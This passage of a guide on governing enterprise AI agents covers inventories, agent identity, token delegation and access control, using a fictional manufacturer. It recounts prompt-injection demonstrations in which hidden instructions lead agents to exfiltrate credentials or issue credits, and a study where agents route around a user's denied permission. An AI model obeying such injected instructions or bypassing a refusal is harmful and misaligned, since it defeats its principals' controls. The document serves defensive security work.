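A second survey by the alliance had 445 respondents in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells agent security software, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. "Unsanctioned" means that nobody approved the agent, though people may still have known about it. Respondents who gave a number must have known of these agents or guessed.

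In Token Security's survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving agents in the past year, compared with 47% in Zenity's survey a few months earlier. The questions and dates differed, so both figures could be accurate, but the gap is a reason not to treat either as precise. Neither press release explains how the alliance recruited respondents, and people who already worry about agents may be more likely to answer.

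Other vendor figures cover different things. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a figure from the security vendor Reco for AI tools, many of which may not be agents. NHI Mgmt Group, a specialist in machine identities, repeats Zenity's finding of more than 150,000 "resources tied to agents and automations" in the systems of very large companies, but one agent can have many such resources.

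The surveys are reasonable evidence that companies often find agents they had not listed, although both sponsors profit if that worries people. The percentages don't show how many agents a particular company has missed. The company's own two-source estimate is better evidence of that, despite its faults.

### What to record about each agent

Once staff know an agent exists, they need enough detail to decide whether it should keep running. The table shows a possible record for the manufacturer's customer-records agent, which vendor B runs inside its own product.

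| Field | Example entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service, by name | The manufacturer decides |
| Purpose | Answer customers, update records, request credits | The manufacturer decides |
| Vendor | Vendor B | The manufacturer, from the contract |
| Model and version | Main model, plus any substitutes | Only vendor B |
| Tools | Record editor, mail sender, credit requests | The manufacturer can observe the tools it switches on; only vendor B can list the built-in ones |
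| Data | Contacts, orders, complaints, incoming mail | The manufacturer can observe what it makes available; only vendor B knows what the agent copies or keeps |
| Credentials | Identifier, scopes and expiry date of each, never the secret itself | The manufacturer for those it issues; only vendor B for those inside the product |
| Agents it can call | Finance agent, office assistant | The manufacturer can observe calls that reach its other agents; only vendor B knows of internal sub-agents |
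| Where it runs | Vendor B's cloud, EU region | Only vendor B |
| Last use | Date of the latest action | The manufacturer can observe changes to its records; only vendor B has the full activity log |
| End date | 30 June 2027, unless the owner renews it | The manufacturer decides |

The last column would differ for the other agents. The manufacturer can fill in almost the whole record for its finance agent, although it depends on the model's supplier to report changes to the model. For supplier D's ordering agent, the manufacturer can observe only the access it has granted and the requests it receives. Supplier D has to provide the rest, and contracts can require it to. Public directories such as the AI Agent Index may help with general facts about a product, but not with one customer's settings.

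Each entry should have a date and a source, because a written statement from vendor B in March is weaker evidence than yesterday's sign-in log. If nobody knows the answer, the field should contain "unknown", which staff can search for, instead of a blank or a guess. NHI Mgmt Group also recommends recording who created the agent and whether anyone has approved it.

The owner is the named person who answers for the agent. The owner approves changes, receives warnings and periodically confirms that the company still needs it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the report on the survey that Zenity commissioned, found that only 15% of organisations had defined owners for more than three-quarters of their agents. The most common answer, given by 34%, was that between 26% and 50% of their agents had owners. A department's name is not enough, because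 the company may need to reach someone at night. The record should connect to the staff directory, so that an owner's departure prompts someone to name a successor. Supplier D's agent needs one person at the supplier who is responsible for the agent itself and one at the manufacturer who is responsible for its access.

### Bills of materials for agents

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. TechInformed reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says it helps organisations identify vulnerabilities and assess risk. If researchers find a flaw in a common code library, a company that holds these bills can search them for that library instead of asking every vendor. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends consulting CISA's documents on the subject when buying agent systems.

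A bill of materials lists the components of a single agent in the inventory. Besides code libraries, it should name the model, its version, its supplier and the company that hosts it. It should also list the system prompt, each tool or MCP server, the data stores that supply the agent's memory or reference material, and any other agents the agent relies on. If a tool contains another agent, the bill should include that agent's bill of materials.

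A vendor that refuses to disclose a system prompt can instead supply a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The customer can then tell that the vendor has altered the instructions, though not how. Tool descriptions need hashes too, because models read them when choosing a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a new description can change an agent's behaviour even when the tool's code stays the same.

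CrowdStrike staged a demonstration of how such a list can help. A coding agent read an online discussion containing a hidden instruction to load a skill (a package of instructions for a particular task) and send out its cloud credentials. CrowdStrike blocked the attempt, then searched its records and found 12 agents that had used the same skill. In a second demonstration, a coding agent installed a plugin from a public repository, and the plugin set up a local MCP server that tried to steal credentials at every tool call. A bill of materials written before the installation would not have included the server. Because agents can add components while they work, staff need to compare the bill with logs of the tools each agent uses.

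### Which agents depend on one supplier's model?

In March 2026, many US defence contractors had to answer this question about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the Department of War (the Pentagon) designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing for contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as the first such designation of an American company.

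The contract clause covering these orders requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied an affected product to the government or used one in their contract work. They must report any they find within three business days, and their plans for correcting the problem within ten. Subcontractors have the same duties. Mayer Brown advised contractors to make an inventory of their Anthropic use. Their invoices from Anthropic would not show all of it, because other vendors build Claude into their products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers, including makers of legal software, had to assess how much their own products relied on Anthropic.

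Suppose the manufacturer also sells ration packs to the US military. A search of the model field shows that the finance agent uses Claude, although cloud C bills for it. Vendor B's bill of materials lists Claude as a backup for when the main model is unavailable, so the customer-records agent is affected too. The model field is "unknown" for the office assistant and supplier D's ordering agent, so staff have to get answers from both companies quickly.

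They also need to know which agents work on the military contract. Mayer Brown notes that the designation did not purport to cover commercial contracts. Anthropic said in a public statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI’s Emerging Vendor Risks*, that the designation cannot affect how contractors use Claude for other customers. The purpose field therefore has to be specific enough to connect an agent to a contract.

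After Anthropic refused to relax its contractual bans on certain military uses, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems, arguing that keeping it there was a national-security risk. Anthropic says the government skipped required steps and now has "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A San Francisco court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on a parallel designation, as Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

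### Comparing the list with what is running

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as someone finishes it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the list of trusted agents with the agents that are live, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not on the list.

When the comparison turns up an agent that is running but unlisted, staff should find out who started it, limit its access if it looks dangerous, and then register or remove it. They should ask the owner before deleting an agent that is listed but idle, because one that helps with the annual accounts may run only once a year. Staff should also look for listed agents whose tools, permissions or model have changed since the last review. Software can make most of these comparisons daily, while owners might confirm each quarter that their agents still have a purpose.

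Many companies neglect to retire agents properly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which reports on a survey paid for by Token Security, found that 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. An agent that is no longer in use may leave behind valid keys and scheduled tasks. Its inventory record should stay open until its owner confirms that these have been removed.

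Automatic registration can speed up the inventory but also weaken it. In another demonstration, CrowdStrike's software found an engineer's coding agent and automatically registered it with an identity provider. If registration alone gives an agent access, a company that automates registration will approve every agent its scanner finds. New entries should therefore start as "found" and change to "approved" only after an owner has accepted responsibility for the agent.

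Denying access to unlisted agents is risky while the inventory is incomplete, since it could stop an agent that the factory depends on. A company can begin by logging the requests it would have refused and contacting the people behind them. Even with a complete inventory, blocking unlisted agents works only if systems can identify the agent making each request. An unlisted coding agent that signs in with an engineer's account would get through because systems would treat it as the engineer.

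## Giving each agent its own identity

Three common ways for an agent to get access are to sign in with an employee's account, to share a service account (an account for software instead of a person) with other agents, and to use its own identity as a separate principal.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What a stolen credential opens | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's login | The person, even when the agent acted | Everything that person can use, until someone changes the password | Almost nothing at first, but the agent stops working when the person leaves |
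| Shared service account | The account, but not which agent used it | Everything that any of the agents needs, often for months | One account to manage, but a new key has to reach every agent at once |
| Separate identity | The agent, and with delegation also the person it worked for | What that one agent may do, until the credential expires | A service that issues credentials, plus a registration and an owner for each agent |

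People now often give agents their personal or work credentials, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from NIST, the US standards institute. This weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. If a payment is released with an employee's login, the employee can blame the agent and the company cannot show otherwise. An agent installed on an employee's own computer under the employee's account causes the same problem. Delegation avoids this problem. When the fictional manufacturer's office assistant fetched the production plan, the employee approved a token for the assistant instead of giving it a password.

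Teams tend to use shared service accounts when deadlines are tight. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a team connects through an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", which the finance system approved automatically. Nobody is named as responsible for the agent, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

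Sharing an account also gives each agent the permissions of all the others. Suppose the manufacturer's staff add a stock-report agent to the finance agent's account. The new agent only needs to read stock levels, but it can also issue credits, and a hidden instruction in a stock file could make it do so. If the account's key leaks, staff have to replace it in both agents at the same time, or one of them will stop working.

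Giving each agent a dedicated service account would be enough to distinguish agents in the log and separate their permissions. NIST goes further and wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It also warns that modern sign-in methods do not by themselves narrow an agent's access. An agent with administrator permissions is just as dangerous when it has its own identity, although its actions are easier to trace.

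### How an agent proves who it is

Many agents have only an API key, a long password that the software sends with each request. NIST points out that such a key, like a bearer token, does not prove identity. Companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A key pair gives better proof. The agent has a private key, and anyone may know the matching public key. The receiving system sends a random number, the agent signs it with the private key, and the system checks the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network, and a thief who records the signature cannot reuse it because the next number will be different. To connect the public key to a name, an issuing authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to, say, the finance agent until a certain time. Key pairs can also protect tokens. With an OAuth extension called Demonstrated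 Proof-of-Possession, a thief cannot use a stolen token without the matching private key.

Someone still has to get the first key to the agent. If a developer copies it into a settings file, anyone who steals the file gets the key. Workload identity removes this step by having the computing platform confirm which software is running. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open framework for this, and the program SPIRE implements it. Booth and colleagues list the two as one possible way to identify agents. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* divides the process into three stages: staff register the agent with its owner and purpose, the system attests the running software (checks what it is and where it runs), and the software then receives a short-lived credential.

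### Issuing an identity to the finance agent

The manufacturer's finance agent runs on cloud C. With SPIRE, it could get its identity as follows.

1. An administrator registers the agent on the manufacturer's SPIRE server. The entry gives it a name, "finance/credit-agent", and sets conditions for receiving that name. The program must run in the finance department's cloud account and come from a software package with a particular hash.

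2. A machine starts up in cloud C. A SPIRE helper program on the machine sends the server a document, signed by cloud C, that identifies the machine. The server checks the signature and accepts the helper.

3. The finance agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. It sends no password, because it has none.

4. The helper examines the agent from outside. It asks the operating system and the cloud's management software which package the program came from and which account started it, then compares the answers with the registration.

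5. The answers match, so the helper generates a key pair and sends the public key to the server. The server returns a certificate with the agent's name, valid for one hour. SPIFFE's name for this credential is an SVID.

6. The agent connects to the ordering system, presents the certificate and proves that it has the private key. The ordering system checks who issued the certificate and whether it has expired, then looks up what "finance/credit-agent" may do. The certificate itself grants no permissions.

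7. After half an hour the helper gets a new certificate, and it keeps doing so while the agent runs. If an administrator deletes the registration, renewals stop and the last certificate expires within the hour.

A thief who copies this certificate and its private key can use them for an hour at most. If the company changed a fixed key once a year, a thief who stole it at a random moment could use it for six months on average. Short lifetimes don't stop an attacker who controls the machine, who can get new certificates just as the agent does. They also make the company dependent on the SPIRE server. If the server fails, the first agents lose access after about 30 minutes and all of them within an hour.

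Attestation also covers less of an AI agent than of an ordinary program. The hash in the first step identifies the package on cloud C. It does not cover the finance agent's model, which runs on its supplier's computers, or any instructions the agent loads from a database when it starts.

### Decentralised identifiers

SPIFFE relies on an issuing server that the company's systems already trust, but a decentralised identifier (DID), a format from the web standards body W3C, does not need one. The holder creates the DID and controls its keys. Anyone who receives the DID can look up a public document listing the holder's public keys and use one to check a signature. The document might be on the holder's website or in a shared ledger.

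Anyone can create a DID, so a valid signature shows that the same holder has come back, but not that the holder is supplier D. To show that the holder is supplier D, a party the manufacturer trusts would have to sign a statement about the holder.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes authenticating agents with decentralised identifiers (DIDs). It argues that OAuth and similar protocols still work for a single agent but are far from sufficient for systems of many interacting agents. NIST, by contrast, expects today's standards to be the foundation for agents. NIST has the stronger case within one company, because the manufacturer already runs an identity provider that its own systems accept. DIDs are more useful between organisations that don't share a provider.

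### What does the identity refer to?

Even when an issuing system can reliably prove a name, it may be unclear what the name stands for. It could stand for at least five things, each useful for a different purpose.

| The identity refers to | Useful for | Cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's product | Blocking a product with a known flaw | One customer's copy from another's |
| The deployed copy | Setting permissions and stopping one agent | Yesterday's model from today's |
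| The model version | Finding every agent that uses a faulty model | The finance agent from any other agent on the same model |
| The task | Limiting access to one job | An agent with a history of mistakes from a new one |
| The responsible organisation | Knowing whom to hold liable | One of its agents from another |

SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, told NIST that an agent's identity should be persistent and belong to an organisation, with a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. It said the agent's permissions should be short-lived and separate for each task. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, instead proposes a short-lived identity bound to a signature of the agent's current code and model.

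The disagreement comes from two uses of identity. Managers need a name that stays the same, or they would have to grant permissions again after every update and could not follow an agent's record over time. Security staff need to know when the agent has changed, because tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. A company can largely meet both needs by giving each deployed copy a lasting name and listing the model version, task and responsible organisation in its credential as details that may change. Systems could then recognise the company's finance agent but refuse it if those details are wrong. The OpenID Foundation (2026) warned NIST that someone may reuse a trusted identity in an untrusted context, and checking these details would help prevent that.

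### The vendor changes the model overnight

Suppose the supplier replaces the finance agent's model overnight. If the agent is identified only by a name that stays the same, the new model runs with the old permissions. The log contains the same name before and after the change, so staff who investigate odd credits the next day see no sign that the model was replaced.

Under the Coalition for Secure AI's proposal, the new model would not match the signature, and the agent would lose its identity until someone approved the change. This is safer, but invoices would pile up every time the supplier released an update. As a compromise, the manufacturer could let the agent keep its identity but remove its riskier permissions. The agent would continue matching invoices, but credits would wait until the owner had run a few hundred old requests through the new model and compared the results.

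All of these rules depend on noticing that the model has changed. The manufacturer can't compute a hash of a rented model because it never has the model's files. It has to rely on the version label that the supplier attaches to each answer, and a supplier might make a small change without updating the label. Model changes are even harder to detect in the customer-records agent, because vendor B controls both the agent and the choice of model and may switch to its backup during an outage. For purchased agents, the only practical control may be a contract that requires the vendor to announce model changes.

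### An agent creates ten sub-agents

The finance agent has 1,000 invoices to match and starts ten sub-agents, each of which handles 100 invoices in three minutes. If all ten use the parent's identity, the log shows one agent doing everything. Staff cannot tell which sub-agent made an error or block one without blocking the rest. Registering each sub-agent by hand would not help either, because all ten would finish before anyone approved them.

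A workable compromise is to derive sub-agents' names from the parent's, such as "finance/credit-agent/task-0417/3", so that each inherits the parent's owner. Their credentials should expire when the task ends. With the one-hour certificates above, ten sub-agents that finished in three minutes would leave ten credentials that worked for another 57 minutes. NIST observes that short-lived agents are common, but that not everyone who deploys them realises their credentials should be short-lived too.

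SPIFFE can attest sub-agents separately only if they run as separate programs. Often they are separate conversations with a model inside the same program, so SPIFFE can attest only that program. The parent agent then has to assign the sub-agents' names itself, which makes the log only as reliable as the parent. A manipulated parent could attribute its own action to a sub-agent. Companies that need dependable names for sub-agents have to run each one in its own process or container, which takes more computing power and engineering time.

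What the ten may do is a separate matter, because a derived name does not have to carry the parent's full permissions.

### The owner leaves the company

If the finance agent used its owner's login, it would stop working when the owner left and the company closed the account. Someone might leave the account open to keep payments moving, and the former employee's login would still work.

A separate identity has the opposite weakness, because the agent carries on with nobody responsible for it. The finance agent should keep its name, since it works for the company and not for its owner. But the manufacturer might stop renewing the agent's certificate if no new owner has accepted the job within 14 days. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, a standard that lets software create, update and remove identities across many systems. SCIM could send such a change to every system that recognises the agent.

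Staff should also cancel any permissions that the former owner personally delegated and replace any fixed keys that the owner could have copied. The office assistant needs a different rule because each of its 600 copies works for one employee. A copy's identity should end when its employee leaves.

### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies, leaving untrusted external agents for later. They published the concept paper through the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems. The project would produce a practice guide with working examples from the centre's laboratory, and might cover agents for office work, security and software development.

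The paper makes no recommendations, but several of its questions correspond to the cases above. It asks whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, which is the problem with the ten sub-agents. It asks whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce that, which matters when a model changes. It asks how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, as a company must do when an owner leaves. It also asks what counts as strong authentication, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

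Comments closed on 2 April. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to a conference session announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub.

The August article drew on those comments and on other discussions with industry. Its authors, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warn against five practices:

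- sharing credentials between people and agents
- using fixed or long-lived keys
- granting broad access
- running agents under local user accounts
- relying too heavily on human approval

An agent that constantly asks permission can teach people to click "allow" without reading. Criminals exploit a similar weakness when they send a user so many sign-in prompts that the user finally accepts one.

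This advice supports giving the ten sub-agents credentials that expire when they do, and a company that follows it will not have an agent running on a former employee's login. It does not cover how to choose a new owner or what should happen to an identity when the model changes.

Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published the second article in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October. NIST had said in August that the article would discuss principles for durable agent design.

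The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and calls it "potential". ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) The centre now accepts feedback continuously, without deadlines. Galluzzo's announcement for a session on 10 November calls the project "planned". Companies that need agent identities now will have to design them from existing standards, without a NIST practice guide.

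### What a proven identity leaves open

A proven identity shows who acted, but not whether the agent behaved as intended or was manipulated. In the earlier case of the €400 credit, attestation would show that the finance agent's package is unaltered, because the hidden instruction arrives as data and changes no program file.

In a reader's comment on NIST's August article, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argues that after a system has identified an agent and given it access, it still has to establish whether the agent has authority for the specific action. Forbes says the system should not carry out the action if it can't establish that authority.

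The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes adding evidence of behaviour to identity. Agents would need a behavioural safety certificate before acting in sensitive settings, and insurers could use the certificates too. Such testing might well keep some unreliable agents away from payments. But a certificate describes only the tested version, so an overnight model change could make it out of date, and no test can include every email an agent will read. A certified customer-records agent might still obey the hidden instruction, and the size of the loss would then depend on how much the finance agent is allowed to pay.

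## Limiting what an agent may do and what it may pass on

An agent working for a user should be allowed to take an action only if the user may take it, the user granted permission for it for this task, and company policy allows agents to take it. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes a version with two conditions, in which an application can do only what both it and its user are allowed to do. Splitting the application's permissions into a task grant and a company policy helps because the user sets the task and the security team writes the policy.

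Suppose an accounts clerk at the fictional manufacturer asks the finance agent to settle a supermarket's complaint.

| Permission | The clerk may | The task grants | Policy allows agents | The agent may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | All customers | This supermarket | All customers | This supermarket |
| Issue credits | Up to €2,000 | Up to €800 | Up to €500 | Up to €500 |
| Read supplier bank details | No | Yes | Yes | No |
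| Release payments | Yes | No | No | No |

For amounts, the overlap is the lowest of the three figures. The row on bank details shows why the clerk's own permissions matter. The finance agent is allowed to read these details for other work, and a standard task form grants access to them. Without the overlap rule, the clerk could use the agent to see data that the company keeps from clerks.

The rule works only if the system can identify who made the original request. In the earlier case of the €400 credit, the instruction came from a customer, who is not allowed to issue credits, so the overlap is empty. But the finance agent received only a request from the customer-records agent.

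### Agents that work with no user present

When the finance agent matches invoices overnight, no user's permissions limit its access. Microsoft uses "application permissions" here, which an administrator grants to the agent itself. An agent that schedules meetings for one employee under a delegated permission can manage only that employee's calendar, but one that draws organisation charts under an application permission might read every employee's profile. A mistake in granting an application permission therefore affects far more data.

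Microsoft blocks some permissions for agents, so even an administrator cannot give an agent full control of all user accounts or make it a Global Administrator. Agents can still hold powerful roles. Microsoft describes the roles open to them as lower-privileged, but its list includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, take a stricter position and let agents act only when a user has delegated authority to them. The head of accounts would then have to delegate the nightly matching to the finance agent. This would make someone responsible for the job, but the head of accounts probably has permission to do far more than match invoices, so those permissions would barely limit the agent. The job would also stop when the head of accounts left the company. The manufacturer might do better to write the missing set of permissions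 itself, allowing the agent to read invoices that arrived since the last run, match them to orders and prepare payments up to a nightly total.

Some agents continue a user's task after the user has left. For such cases, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets the authorisation server issue the agent a refresh token, which the agent can trade for new access tokens. The user's permissions should still limit what the agent may do, but they may have changed since the task began, so the server should check them again at each renewal.

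### Who gave the authority and who is using it

In a token exchange, software presents a token it already has and receives a new one for the next service. The request can include a subject token, which identifies the person on whose behalf the request is made, and an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. The new token can identify both.

Suppose the clerk asks the office assistant to deal with the complaint. The assistant passes the task to the customer-records agent, which requests a credit from the finance agent. The finance agent could receive a token with these contents:

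```
{
  "iss": "manufacturer-identity-provider",
  "aud": "finance-agent",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "scope": "credits:request",
  "act": {
    "sub": "customer-records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer, "aud" identifies the service that may accept the token, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The authority comes from the clerk, who is the subject ("sub"). The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and the nested "act" field identifies the agent that had the task before.

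If the identity provider left out both "act" fields, the token would allow impersonation, and the request would appear to the finance agent to come from the clerk. Jones and colleagues note that impersonation can still be limited in scope, in time or to a single use. But the finance agent could not apply the €500 limit for agents, because the token would not show that an agent was acting. South recommends delegation with both identities in the token, which provides an auditable link from the start.

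Under the standard, the receiving service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors in the nested history as information only. The manufacturer therefore can't have the finance agent refuse a credit because supplier D's agent handled the task two steps earlier. The manufacturer's identity provider would have to apply that rule when issuing the token. A "may_act" field can help, since it lists who may become the actor for a given subject.

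An agent should pass on no more authority than it received. The clerk might allow the assistant to read one complaint and arrange a credit of up to €300. The assistant could pass both permissions to the customer-records agent, which could then pass on only the permission to arrange the credit, valid for one use within ten minutes. Token exchange permits this narrowing but does not guarantee it, because the authorisation server decides what the new token contains.

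Some designs build the guarantee into the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, mentions one called CAPMAS, which uses tokens called macaroons. Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them. Each added restriction is combined with the current signature to compute a new one. The next agent receives only the new signature, so it cannot go back to the version with wider permissions.

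Under strict narrowing, an agent cannot pass on a permission it lacks, so the office assistant must hold the right to arrange a credit even though it never issues one. An attacker who hijacks the assistant gets that right too. The finance agent could instead treat the message as only a request and use its own permissions, but then the clerk's permissions would no longer limit the credit.

Longer chains also lack a common format. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) states that existing specifications provide building blocks but no consistent way to represent delegated actors. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of it each recipient can see. Both documents are drafts, so a company can't assume its vendors support either. The gaps become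 more serious when tokens cross between organisations.

### Least privilege when the agent chooses its own plan

Least privilege means giving software only the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its steps while it works, so the permissions it needs depend on its plan.

Suppose the finance agent has to find duplicates among 1,000 invoices. It could compare them on cloud C or upload them to an outside analysis service. If it plans to upload them, it needs permission to send invoices outside the company. A tool that limits permissions to what the plan needs would grant this one, even though the task can be done without it.

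Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. In their notation, Π*q*(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* to quality standard *q*, *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and *G* is what the user has already granted. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π*q*(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

The agent should look for a good enough plan that needs no new permissions. If it finds none, it can ask for a wider grant, offer a reduced result or ask what the user wants. The agent may have to look at some data before it knows which plans would work, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first. Some plans are also hard to rank, such as one that needs sensitive files but keeps them in-house and one that sends less sensitive data to an outside firm.

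*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents try other approaches after a user denies permission. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue another way, and could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit. A company should therefore write its rules about outcomes where it can. For example, a rule that invoices may not leave the company covers every upload tool, including those that a ban on a single tool would miss.

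### What existing mechanisms enforce and assume

Zhou and Zhang sort research from 2024 to 2026 into four families.

| Family | What it enforces | What it assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | Restrictions taken from task descriptions, company rules and user preferences | The translation into checks keeps the intended meaning | Conseca derives a policy for each task from context designated as trusted |
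| Identity and delegation | Who acts for whom, and how much authority each agent receives | Identity issuers are trustworthy, and services verify tokens and interpret them correctly | AIP ties delegated authority to particular calls with signed credentials |
| Action and resource enforcement | Which tool calls, web requests and file operations can go ahead | Every route passes through the check, and the check has an accurate model of what each operation does | Progent tests tool calls and their inputs against policy |
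| Information-flow control | Where data may go, and what it may influence, after an agent has read it | Labels on the data are accurate and survive each step | CaMeL tracks which values depend on which sources |

A company needs several of these controls together. An identity system can establish that the finance agent is acting for the clerk, but it cannot track whether an invoice's contents end up in an email. Information-flow control can, but it needs a policy that specifies who may receive the email.

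The survey's central claim is that "a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next." For example, permission to read a document does not include permission to send it. Restrictions can also be lost when a permission is translated between components. The clerk in the earlier example allowed a credit of up to €300 for one supermarket, but the token's scope is just "credits:request". The finance agent can check that token correctly and still credit €500 to another customer. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to put the customer and the amount into the token or have the finance agent look up the original grant.

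Zhou and Zhang also propose "effect contracts", which describe what data a tool may read, where it may send the data and what it may change. An enforcement system could compare these effects with the approved policy before each call. Someone would have to keep the contracts current, since a vendor can change where its tool sends data without changing the tool's name or inputs.

The survey compares published designs but does not test them. Its argument about boundaries doesn't depend on tests, because one example is enough to show that a valid token can permit a forbidden action. It is still unknown how often commercial products lose restrictions in this way.

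### A framework based on relationships

A framework by Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, extends a method that derives permissions from relationships. For example, an employee who is a viewer of a folder may view an invoice in it. Google's Zanzibar uses this method, as does OpenFGA, the open-source system that the framework uses. The framework adds agents, their sessions and the areas of an organisation in which they may work, called scopes. These are different from the scope in a token.

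Five relations do most of the work:

- "viewer" connects a person to a folder
- "delegatee" connects a person or agent to an agent that may act for them, with conditions such as an expiry time
- "actor" connects a session to the agent running in it
- "holder" connects a work area to a session that is active there
- "in_scope" connects a folder to its work area

Suppose the clerk is a viewer of the folder "2026 invoices", which belongs to the finance area. The clerk delegates to the finance agent until 18:00, and the agent starts a session in the finance area. The agent can now view the folder. It loses access at 18:00, or earlier if someone removes its session or the clerk's own access. If the finance agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs a delegation from the finance agent and a session in the finance area.

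Seven rules add this arrangement to a company's existing permissions:

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| R0 | Adds agents, sessions and work areas to the model |
| R1 | Attaches folders and other resources to work areas, and finds the agents active there |
| R2 | Finds every agent that a delegation chain connects to a person with the permission |
| R3 | Keeps only the agents that both R1 and R2 found |
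| R4 | Adds those agents to the existing permission |
| R5 | Allows time limits and other conditions on delegations |
| R6 | Allows time limits and other restrictions on sessions in a work area |

For a folder *o*, let *H*(*o*) be the people who may view it, *S*(*o*) the agents with an active session in its area, and *D*(*o*) the agents that a delegation chain connects to someone in *H*(*o*). Those who may view it are then

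*H*(*o*) ∪ (*S*(*o*) ∩ *D*(*o*))

Ibrahim and Li prove that employees' access stays exactly as it was. They also prove that an agent has access only if some person has the same permission, a valid delegation chain leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right area. The second result holds because agents are a new type of principal and cannot qualify under the old rules for people. They can get access only through the part of the formula that R4 added, which requires both the session and the chain.

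The theorem guarantees that *some* authorised person has delegated to the agent, but not that this person made the request. Suppose the head of payroll and a clerk both delegate to a shared finance agent, and the clerk asks it for the payroll file. The check succeeds because the head of payroll is allowed to view the file. The published rules don't rule this out, because they connect a session to an agent but not to a user. The manufacturer could give each user a separate copy of the agent, or add the requesting user to the check. The framework also leaves each company to define what counts as a narrower delegation.

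Ibrahim and Li tested speed by comparing 13 cases with and without the added rules, using artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest case had 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships. They ran 1,000 operations in each case, and when agents were included, a fifth of these changed delegations and sessions. With the rules, the median check took at most 32% longer and stayed under 7 milliseconds on a laptop processor. The mean time more than doubled in the largest cases, so some checks were much slower. Memory use grew by up to 20%.

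That is fast enough for most office work. The tests did not include attacks, and the framework protects a resource only if every access to it goes through the framework's checks. It also has no general way to count accesses, so it would let an agent read any number of records one at a time.

### Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

In Forrester's case of the 200 customer records, separately permitted reads add up to a forbidden bulk export. To catch this, a system has to remember earlier reads and compare them with a limit, or budget. It should store at least the following:

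| Stored item | Why the system needs it |
|---|---|
| The task, the user and every agent involved | New sessions and sub-agents must share one budget |
| The identifier of each customer whose record an agent read | Reading 200 customers' records is different from opening one record 200 times |
| The time of each read | The limit can cover any 24 hours instead of restarting at midnight |
| Reads that are still in progress | Two agents must not both use the last place in the budget |
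| Files and messages produced from the records | The harm comes from compiling the records |

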